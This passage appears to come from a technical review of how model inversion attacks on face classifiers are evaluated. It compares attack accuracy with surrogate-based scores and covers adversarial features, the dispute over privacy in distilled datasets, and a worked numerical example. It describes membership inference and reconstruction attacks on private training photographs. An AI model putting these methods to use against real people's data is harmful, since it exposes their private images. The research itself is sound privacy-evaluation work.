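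A GAN's generator is trained to fool the discriminator and never has to account for any particular photograph. If it generates only balloons against a blue sky, and each image is convincing on its own, the discriminator may provide little training signal for adding balloons on the ground or seen from inside. In theory, a perfect discriminator would detect that blue skies were too common, but Shmelkov and colleagues point out that GAN training is often too unstable for the generator to learn all the variety in the data.

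Most model inversion attacks encourage variety even less, because their loss does not reward a set of faces for covering the person's different poses and expressions. The variational attack by Wang and colleagues is an exception.

Compression accounts for part of VQ-VAE-2's poor FID. When Ravuri and Vinyals used the model only to compress and restore real photographs, the results looked almost identical to the originals, and a classifier trained on them reached 69.9% accuracy. The restored images still had an FID of 8.7, worse than that of BigGAN-deep at a truncation of 1.0.

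A high Classification Accuracy Score doesn't prove that the images are good, either. The ideal classifier for a generated set is also ideal for real photographs whenever

p_gen(x | y) / p_gen(x) = p(x | y) / p(x)

for every real image x and class y, where p is the distribution of real images and p_gen that of generated ones. A generator that returns a perfect photograph half the time and meaningless noise the other half satisfies this, as long as the noise never looks like a photograph. Both probabilities on the left are then half of what they should be, and the ratio is unchanged. So junk in a reconstructed set need not hurt a surrogate much if it is easy to tell from faces. A generator that has memorised its training photographs would also get a perfect score, which matters for privacy because the score alone can't separate copies from new images.

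*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) tests thirteen open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025 on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The newer models produce better-looking images and follow prompts more closely, but classifiers trained on their images do progressively worse on real photographs.

### Images whose labels look wrong

For the opposite case, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, built training sets that look completely mislabelled. The procedure was:

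1. Train an ordinary classifier on real images.
2. Take a training image x, perhaps of a dog, and pick a new class t at random, perhaps "cat".
3. Change the pixels of x very slightly, so that the classifier now sees t.
4. Store the altered image with the label t.

Step 3 solves

x_adv = argmin L(x′, t) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where L is the classifier's loss and ε limits the size of the change. To a person, the altered image is still a dog, and "cat" is simply the wrong label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new classifier on these images and tested it on real, unaltered test images with their correct labels.

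In a second version, the new class depended on the old one, so every dog might become a "cat" and every cat a "bird". The table gives the accuracy on real test images. Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
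| Altered images, fixed swap of labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. A person who learned the classes from either altered set would do no better, and one who learned from the set with the fixed swap would get nearly everything wrong.

The explanation is the non-robust features that Smith and colleagues later applied to model inversion. Ilyas and colleagues define them for two classes, with y = +1 or −1. A feature f, which turns an image into a number, is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

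E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change δ to the image:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Real cat photographs contain faint patterns that help identify cats, and a tiny change can add these patterns to a picture of a dog. When the new labels are random, the visible content of the images is almost unrelated to the labels, so the added patterns are nearly all that the new classifier can learn from. The same patterns occur in real cat photographs, so the classifier does well on those too.

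The new classifier might have learned from traces of visible features added by the small change, but a follow-up analysis that Ilyas and colleagues cite found that such traces give only a little accuracy with random labels. The fixed swap is stronger evidence against this explanation. In it, the visible content reliably predicts the label during training but indicates the wrong class at test time, so a classifier that relied on it entirely would have failed. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it must have learned a good deal from the faint patterns even though an easier signal was available. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same conclusion from this result.

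A classifier can therefore learn to recognise a class from images in which nobody could see that class. This is the clearest evidence that a knowledge extraction score can be high without any recognisable face. It also bears on whether a surrogate merely copies a decision rule. The faint patterns in the altered images come from the first classifier, which learned them from real, correctly labelled images, so training on the altered images passes that knowledge to the new classifier.

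### Which false positives could train a surrogate

Some images that fool a classifier don't carry such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite an experiment in which a new classifier couldn't learn the real classes from adversarial examples designed to fool only one network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls examples that don't use the data's features "adversarial bugs". By contrast, when Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the set with swapped labels, the ones that did best on real images were also the ones that the original adversarial examples fooled most often.

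This suggests that a surrogate trained on the false positives in Ho and colleagues' study, which are Type I adversarial examples by their definition, would probably learn something about the private people. Gemini rejected those faces, but they transferred well to evaluation classifiers.

There are two reasons for caution. Ilyas and colleagues could change each pixel freely, while most attacks are limited to images that a face generator can produce, and Smith and colleagues' results suggest that generators reproduce faint patterns poorly. A face may also transfer without any invisible pattern, because its hairline is right even though its nose is wrong. The surrogate might learn from either invisible patterns or partly correct faces, but only the partly correct faces would show the attacker some of the person's appearance.

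The altered images also don't reproduce the BiDO result, where the evaluation classifier rejected most of the faces from the strongest BiDO models. The altered images fool classifiers similar to the original one, so an evaluation classifier might accept many of them. Attack accuracy and the knowledge extraction score could then both be high, even though people would disagree with the labels.

### The dispute over distilled datasets

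Dataset distillation, also called dataset condensation, compresses a large training set into a small synthetic one that should train a classifier almost as well, whether or not the images look right. One method, distribution matching, starts with noise or real images and adjusts them until their average features match those of the full training set in many randomly initialised networks. A small network trained on 50 of these images per class can reach over 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

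Dong, Zhao and Lyu (2022), in *Privacy for Free*, proposed that a company could publish such a set, or train on it, instead of using its customers' photographs directly. They tested this mainly with membership inference, in which an attacker has a photograph and tries to work out whether it was in the original training set. They scored the attacks by

advantage = 2 × (share of correct guesses − 50%)

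so that guessing scores zero and a perfect attack scores 100%. For distribution matching on CIFAR-10, with one synthetic image for every hundred real ones and a random start, the advantage was 1.06%, give or take 1.20. Models trained directly on a random 1% of the real images gave 92.8%. When the method started from real images, an attack on those images still had an advantage of 64%.

They also tested what they called visual privacy by finding the real faces closest to each synthetic one. The matches shared the outline of the face but not details such as the shape of the eyes. They took the lack of close matches as further evidence of protection. This is an instance-level check, much like feature distance.

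Carlini, Feldman and Nasr (2022) replied in *No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* that the main comparison was wrong. Dong and colleagues had tested distribution matching on the whole dataset, half of which was in the training set, but had tested the random 1% only on the images in that 1% and an equal number of others. A model trained on 1% of the images can reveal almost nothing about the other 99%, so a fair comparison includes them. With them included, the advantage for the random 1% was 1.6% instead of 92.8%, and distribution matching was not significantly better.

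The protection also reduced accuracy. A classifier trained on the distilled set reached 59%. Carlini and colleagues trained the same architecture on the full data with differential privacy and reached 61% with a formal privacy guarantee. Other published models with stronger guarantees reached 64% and 66%.

Their most informative test used a bad case instead of the average one. They made two versions of the CIFAR-10 training set, one with a single image of a chosen class and the other with two. After distilling each version many times and training models on the results, they could always tell which version a model came from. An attacker could therefore detect whether the second image had been used, even though the average advantage on the full dataset was close to zero. A company that trained its classifier on only one or two photographs of an employee would face much the same risk.

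The two groups also disagreed about the theory. For simple linear features, Dong and colleagues showed that distribution matching turns each starting image s′ into

s = s′ − mean(S′) + mean(T)

where S′ is the set of starting images and T the set of real ones. If the starting images are themselves real, the two averages nearly cancel and the method publishes them almost unchanged. If they are noise, the result is noise plus the average real image. Carlini and colleagues argue that such a shift can't noticeably improve a training set. That seems too strong, because the method shifts each class separately and the averages differ between classes. Dong and colleagues report about 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from images that look like noise over a blurred background. So class averages alone can train a weak classifier, though a much worse one than practical distillation does.

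### The 2026 attack on distilled sets

In *Turning Black Box into White Box*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind the 2021 inversion attack, attacked newer distillation methods. These methods create synthetic images that make a network's weights change during training as they would on the real images. The attacker downloads the distilled set, uses training losses to work out which method and architecture produced it, and trains a local copy of the model. The attacker then uses the copy for membership inference and model inversion.

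These are some of the CIFAR-10 results for sets distilled with a ResNet-18. MTT and SelMatch are distillation methods. The fourth column is the share of correct membership guesses on a balanced test, and the fifth is the share of members the attack finds when it wrongly flags only 0.1% of non-members.

| Method | Images per class | Accuracy of a model trained on the set | Membership guesses correct | Members found | Inversion attack accuracy |
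|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTT | 100 | 54.6% | 70% | 3.2% | 77% |
| MTT | 1,000 | 64.3% | 82% | 19.9% | 89% |
| SelMatch | 100 | 78.2% | 88% | 45.7% | 94% |
| SelMatch | 1,000 | 83.2% | 94% | 74.8% | 95% |

Sets that train better classifiers also seem to leak more. Chen and colleagues accept that older distillation methods may offer some privacy, but argue that newer ones store too much of the original model in the images.

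However, the size of the leak is uncertain. The paper describes using 80% of the training images for distillation and giving the attacker the other 20% as "member samples". Taken literally, this means those members were not used to make the distilled set. The attacker's auxiliary data also includes CINIC-10, which combines all of CIFAR-10 with a larger set of shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. If the non-members were mostly ImageNet photographs, the attack could have scored well by distinguishing CIFAR-10 from ImageNet, and a better local model would have made that easier. SelMatch also starts from a selection of real images and updates only part of it, so some of its leakage may come from real images that it hardly changed.

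The inversion results are even weaker evidence. Chen and colleagues count a reconstruction as a recovered member if a classifier trained on the real data assigns it to the intended class, so on CIFAR-10 any convincing image of a horse would count as a recovered horse. Guidance from the local model raised attack accuracy from 47% to 94%, so the distilled set supplied information about the classes. But neither attack accuracy nor feature distance, the other measure they used, shows that the attack recovered particular training images.

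Carlini and colleagues' test with one or two images therefore shows more cleanly that distilled sets can leak, although it covers only an extreme case of distribution matching. It still undermines the visual privacy check, because a synthetic set with no close match to a private photograph can still reveal that the photograph was used.

### How far this applies to model inversion

These experiments show that synthetic images can be recognisable but train a model badly, or be unrecognisable but train it well. They don't show how often either happens in reconstructed sets, which are made differently. The GANs were trained on real images of the classes they had to generate, while an inversion attacker's generator is trained only on images of other people. Distillation optimises images for training, but an attack optimises them for the target model's confidence. The dispute over distillation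 was also mostly about whether an attacker can tell that a photograph was used in training, which requires already having the photograph.

The methods of these studies can be applied to model inversion more readily than their numerical results. Researchers who hold the private photographs could repeat Shmelkov and colleagues' controls by removing some of each person's photographs, or corrupting them, and computing attack accuracy and the knowledge extraction score each time. This would show how far each score moves when only variety or only image quality changes. They could also train fresh surrogates on 5, 10, 20 and 50 reconstructions per person. If the knowledge extraction score stopped rising after five, the additional reconstructions would be adding little.

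## What the cases share and where they differ

In nearly every case so far, the images stayed the same and only the evaluation changed. The table compares the main cases.

| Images | Higher result | Lower result | Proposed cause | Status of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces drawn from a fitted distribution (Chen and colleagues) | Evaluation classifier: attack accuracy more than doubled | FID: improved by 14% | The search avoids codes that succeed by luck | Conjecture |
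| Masked photographs completed by the 2020 attack (Yuan and colleagues) | New classifier: 92.8% | Evaluation classifier: 30.5% | The attacker already had useful pixels | Partly established |
| Faces from the MID model, FaceScrub (Struppek and colleagues) | Surrogate: 12 points above no defence | Evaluation classifier: 2 points below no defence | Unclear | Conjecture |
| Faces from the strongest BiDO model, CelebA (Struppek and colleagues) | Surrogate: 41.4% | Evaluation classifier: 8.1% | Errors average out, or rejected faces are partly right | Conjecture |
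| Plug & Play faces from a ResNet-18 (Ho and colleagues) | Evaluation classifier: 91.4% | Gemini: 28.4% | Target model and evaluation classifier share features | Transfer established, kind of feature conjectured |
| Faces from an adversarially trained model (Smith and colleagues) | Adversarially trained judge: 90.1% | Standard judge: 43.0% | Shared features, or a real likeness that the standard judge misses | Conjecture |
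| Faces from a negatively smoothed model, FaceScrub (Struppek and colleagues) | None | Evaluation classifier: 14.3%; surrogate: 16.5% | The attack's search failed | Established for attack accuracy |
| Plug & Play faces from a VGG16 (Li and colleagues) | Evaluation classifier: 97.7% | Coverage: 0.32 | The attack's objective doesn't reward variety | Partly established |
| BigGAN-deep images at the lowest truncation (Ravuri and Vinyals) | Inception Score: above real photographs | New classifier: 5.1% | Missing variety | Established |
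| Slightly altered pictures with random new labels (Ilyas and colleagues) | New classifier: 63.3% | People: the labels look wrong | Non-robust features | Established |

The evaluation classifier gives the higher result in some rows and the lower one in others. So the knowledge extraction score isn't just a stricter or more lenient version of attack accuracy, and no single correction would make the two agree. The causes of the disagreement are best established for images that didn't come from a model inversion attack.

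### A numerical example

Suppose each photograph reduces to a single number, and there are only two people, A and B. A's private photographs follow N(−1, 1), a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. B's follow N(+1, 1). The evaluation classifier has its boundary at 0 and assigns anything below it to A and anything above it to B. The surrogate classifier has its boundary, m, midway between the average reconstruction of A and the average reconstruction of B. As long as A's average is the lower one,

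knowledge extraction score = ½ [ Φ(m + 1) + Φ(1 − m) ]

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The first term is the share of A's photographs below the boundary, and the second is the share of B's above it. The score is highest at m = 0, where both terms equal Φ(1), or 84.1%. No classifier can score higher, because the two people's photographs overlap.

Here are four sets of reconstructions that an attack might return:

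| Set | A | B | Attack accuracy | m | A's photographs right | B's photographs right | Knowledge extraction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 100% | 1.9 | 99.8% | 18.4% | 59.1% |
| 2 | 45% at −2, 55% at 0.5 | 45% at 2, 55% at −0.5 | 45% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 1.5 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 65.1% |
| 4 | −10 | 10 | 100% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

### Set 1: every image passes, but the surrogate learns badly

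Both points are on the correct side of 0, so attack accuracy is 100%. The surrogate's boundary is (−0.1 + 3.9)/2 = 1.9. The surrogate correctly classifies Φ(2.9) = 99.8% of A's photographs but only Φ(−0.9) = 18.4% of B's. Its average accuracy is 59.1%.

This resembles the loss of variety in BigGAN-deep at low truncation, and perhaps in the last step of Plug & Play.

Set 1 does badly in this example because its points are off-centre, not because they lack variety. The surrogate uses only the two averages, so a set containing only copies of one point at −1 and one at +1 would still score the full 84.1%.

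Adding a second number, for pose, fixes this. Pose has the distribution N(0, 1) for both people and is independent of identity. Suppose the attack returns A only turned left, at (−1, −1), and B only turned right, at (1, 1). The evaluation classifier does not use pose, so attack accuracy is still 100%. The surrogate's boundary is the line where identity plus pose equals zero, so its predictions depend partly on pose, which carries no information about identity. For B's photographs, that sum has mean 1 and variance 2, so the surrogate classifies Φ(1/√2) = 76.0% of them correctly. The same holds for A. With more extreme returned poses, at −2 and 2, the surrogate's accuracy falls to 67.3%. If the returned poses varied and averaged zero for each person, it would return to 84.1%.

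### Set 2: most images fail, but the surrogate learns well

Only the points at −2 for A and 2 for B are on the correct side, so attack accuracy is 45%. A's average is 0.45 × (−2) + 0.55 × 0.5 = −0.625, and B's is 0.625. The boundary is therefore at 0, and the surrogate gets the best possible score.

The corresponding case is the strongest BiDO model on CelebA. The example shows that a surrogate can learn from a set in which most images fail, but only because these failures are mild. If A's failures were at 2 and B's at −2, A's average would be 0.2 and B's −0.2. A surrogate that assigned each photograph to the nearer average would swap the two people and score 15.9%. If only 8.1% of the images succeeded, as with BiDO, the failures would have to lie within about 0.18 of the boundary to keep the averages in the right order.

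With only two people, every failed image of A counts as an image of B. The failures can be spread over many wrong people when there are 1,000, so a real surrogate may tolerate many more failures.

The example also can't represent the other explanation for BiDO, which is that rejected faces are partly right. It describes each face with one number, and it would need at least two to describe a face with the right jaw and the wrong nose.

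### Set 3: two exact copies score poorly

Suppose the attack has recovered two private photographs exactly, as the points at 1 and 2. Attack accuracy is still only 50%, because A's point is on B's side of 0. The surrogate's boundary is at 1.5, so its accuracy is Φ(2.5) = 99.4% on A, Φ(−0.5) = 30.9% on B, and 65.1% overall.

The points in Set 3 score low because they are untypical, especially A's, which is two standard deviations above A's mean. Copying doesn't explain the low scores, since copying one randomly chosen photograph of each person would give an average attack accuracy of 84.1% and an average knowledge extraction score of about 75%.

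This set corresponds to the attempts to count recovered photographs, but published attacks show nearly the reverse pattern, with high attack accuracy and few photographs that have a close match. The 50% is also unrealistic for the usual evaluation classifier, which was trained on the copied photographs and accepted nearly all of those that Li and colleagues tested. An evaluation classifier trained on other photographs of the same people, as in Shumaker and colleagues' pipeline, would be more likely to reject an atypical copy.

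### Set 4: both scores are high, but no data is recovered

The points at −10 and 10 are on the correct sides, so attack accuracy is 100%. Their midpoint is 0, so the surrogate learns the right boundary and scores 84.1%. Yet each point is nine standard deviations from the mean of the person it is supposed to represent.

Sets 2 and 4 get the same knowledge extraction score, but a one-dimensional version of FID is below 0.001 for Set 2 and about 74 for Set 4.

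In the closest case, Ilyas and colleagues trained a useful classifier on altered pictures whose labels looked wrong to people. The false positives in Ho and colleagues' study are a looser match because they still look like ordinary faces. An attack without a generator can end up much further away. *Rank Matters* (2024), which presents the CALoR defence, gives an example with points in a plane. The attack ended about 1.7 units from the targeted point against ordinary networks, 3.4 units away against a network with low-rank compression, and 19.3 units away when tanh was added to the compressed network.

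Set 4's score also depends on a convenient symmetry. If the attack had pushed B to 14 instead of 10, the boundary would have moved to 2 and the score would have dropped to 57.9%. Because each image is a single number, all classifiers have to use the same feature, so the example can't show why two of them would disagree about a face.

### The separate causes

Averaging over errors can make the knowledge extraction score much higher than attack accuracy. Shmelkov and colleagues used noisy images to show that a classifier can learn to ignore random damage, but nobody has shown that this explains the BiDO result. Other results from Struppek and colleagues suggest that the kind of error matters more than the number. They optimised 200 faces per person on a negatively smoothed model and had three models each select 50 of them. Attack accuracy was 14% to 18%, and the knowledge extraction score was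 16% to 22%. When an undefended model chose the starting faces instead, with no final selection, attack accuracy was still 17%, but the knowledge extraction score was 37%. The second set may have been more varied, or its failed images may have started closer to the right person.

Missing variety, by contrast, lowers the knowledge extraction score while attack accuracy stays high. The truncation experiment shows this for generated images, but the evidence for model inversion is less direct. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) describes an attack with a diversity setting. Raising that setting increased coverage but lowered attack accuracy. The experiment predates the knowledge extraction score, so it doesn't show whether the extra variety would have improved a surrogate's accuracy despite the additional failures.

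Attack accuracy can also be too high because the target model and the evaluation classifier share features that people don't use, or rely too heavily on a few that people do. Ho and colleagues write in their abstract that many false positives "likely contain" adversarial features, but in their main finding they write that the false positives "indeed contain" them. The transfer test supports only the more cautious wording.

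Fewer shared features could have the opposite effect and make the evaluation classifier reject good likenesses. In the same study, the classifier rejected 10% of the faces that Gemini accepted from an undefended ResNet-101, 57% of those from a TL-DMI model and 69% of those from a negatively smoothed one. If BiDO also caused such rejections, attack accuracy against it would fall more than its knowledge extraction score. But Gemini accepted only 10.5% of the negatively smoothed model's faces, few enough that many of those acceptances could be errors, and some of the classifier's rejections may therefore be correct.

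Unusual photographs matter when the goal is to recover particular images. A perfect copy of one can be a poor guide to how the person usually looks, so it may add little to either score. It is doubtful that the usual attacks recover such photographs at all. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* found that models which memorised their training data as fully as possible still resisted reconstruction, while attacks succeeded against models trained without 97% of the pixels in the training images. This conflicts with Wen and colleagues' conclusion that memorisation is associated with successful reconstruction, although their experiment also changed the number of photographs per person. If the attacks mostly recover features common to a class, an unusual photograph may be hard to extract even when the model has memorised it.

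Finally, a surrogate can learn the target model's decision rule even if the attack recovers no private data. The altered pictures show that this is possible. It remains a conjecture for reconstructions, but one comparison in Struppek and colleagues' results makes it more plausible. On CelebA, faces reconstructed from the strongest BiDO model were further from the private photographs in FaceNet's representation than those from the negatively smoothed ResNet-152 (1.13 against 1.04), and the evaluation classifier accepted fewer of them (8% against 26%). Yet the surrogate trained on the BiDO model's faces scored 41%, while the one trained on the smoothed model's faces scored only 7%.

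So neither measure of likeness predicted which set would train the better surrogate. The 7% may be unusually low, since a ResNeXt-50 trained with negative label smoothing had a similar distance, 1.01, and gave a surrogate that scored 34%, but even that is below BiDO's 41%. The surrogate may have copied the target's decision rule, or the reconstructed faces may be right in a few useful features and wrong elsewhere. The result is consistent with both.

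### Why both scores were low for negative smoothing

The numerical example starts with finished reconstructions, so it cannot represent an attack whose search fails. The changed attack shows that the search failed with negative label smoothing on FaceScrub, but how it failed is less clear.

The premature saturation that Zhang and colleagues proposed in *Confidently Wrong* may not be the whole explanation. *Rank Matters* found that the target model's confidence in the targeted person stayed low throughout when IF-GMI attacked some of the harder identities on a negatively smoothed model with ImageNet pretraining. Struppek and colleagues also found that the gradient kept changing direction from one step to the next, sometimes almost reversing. Both findings suggest that the search wanders instead of stopping early, at least for difficult identities.

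The standard attack mostly failed on that model, but when Smith and colleagues plotted the gradients for two people, the plots showed the outlines of the eyes, nose and mouth.

Changing the attack can reverse the apparent effect of the defence. In *Rank Matters*, negative smoothing lowered IF-GMI's accuracy on small CelebA images from 34% to 21%, but raised the pseudo-label-guided attack's accuracy from 58% to 92%. The second attack's faces also moved closer to the private photographs, with the FaceNet distance falling from 0.93 to 0.70, so the rise in accuracy probably wasn't due only to more false positives.
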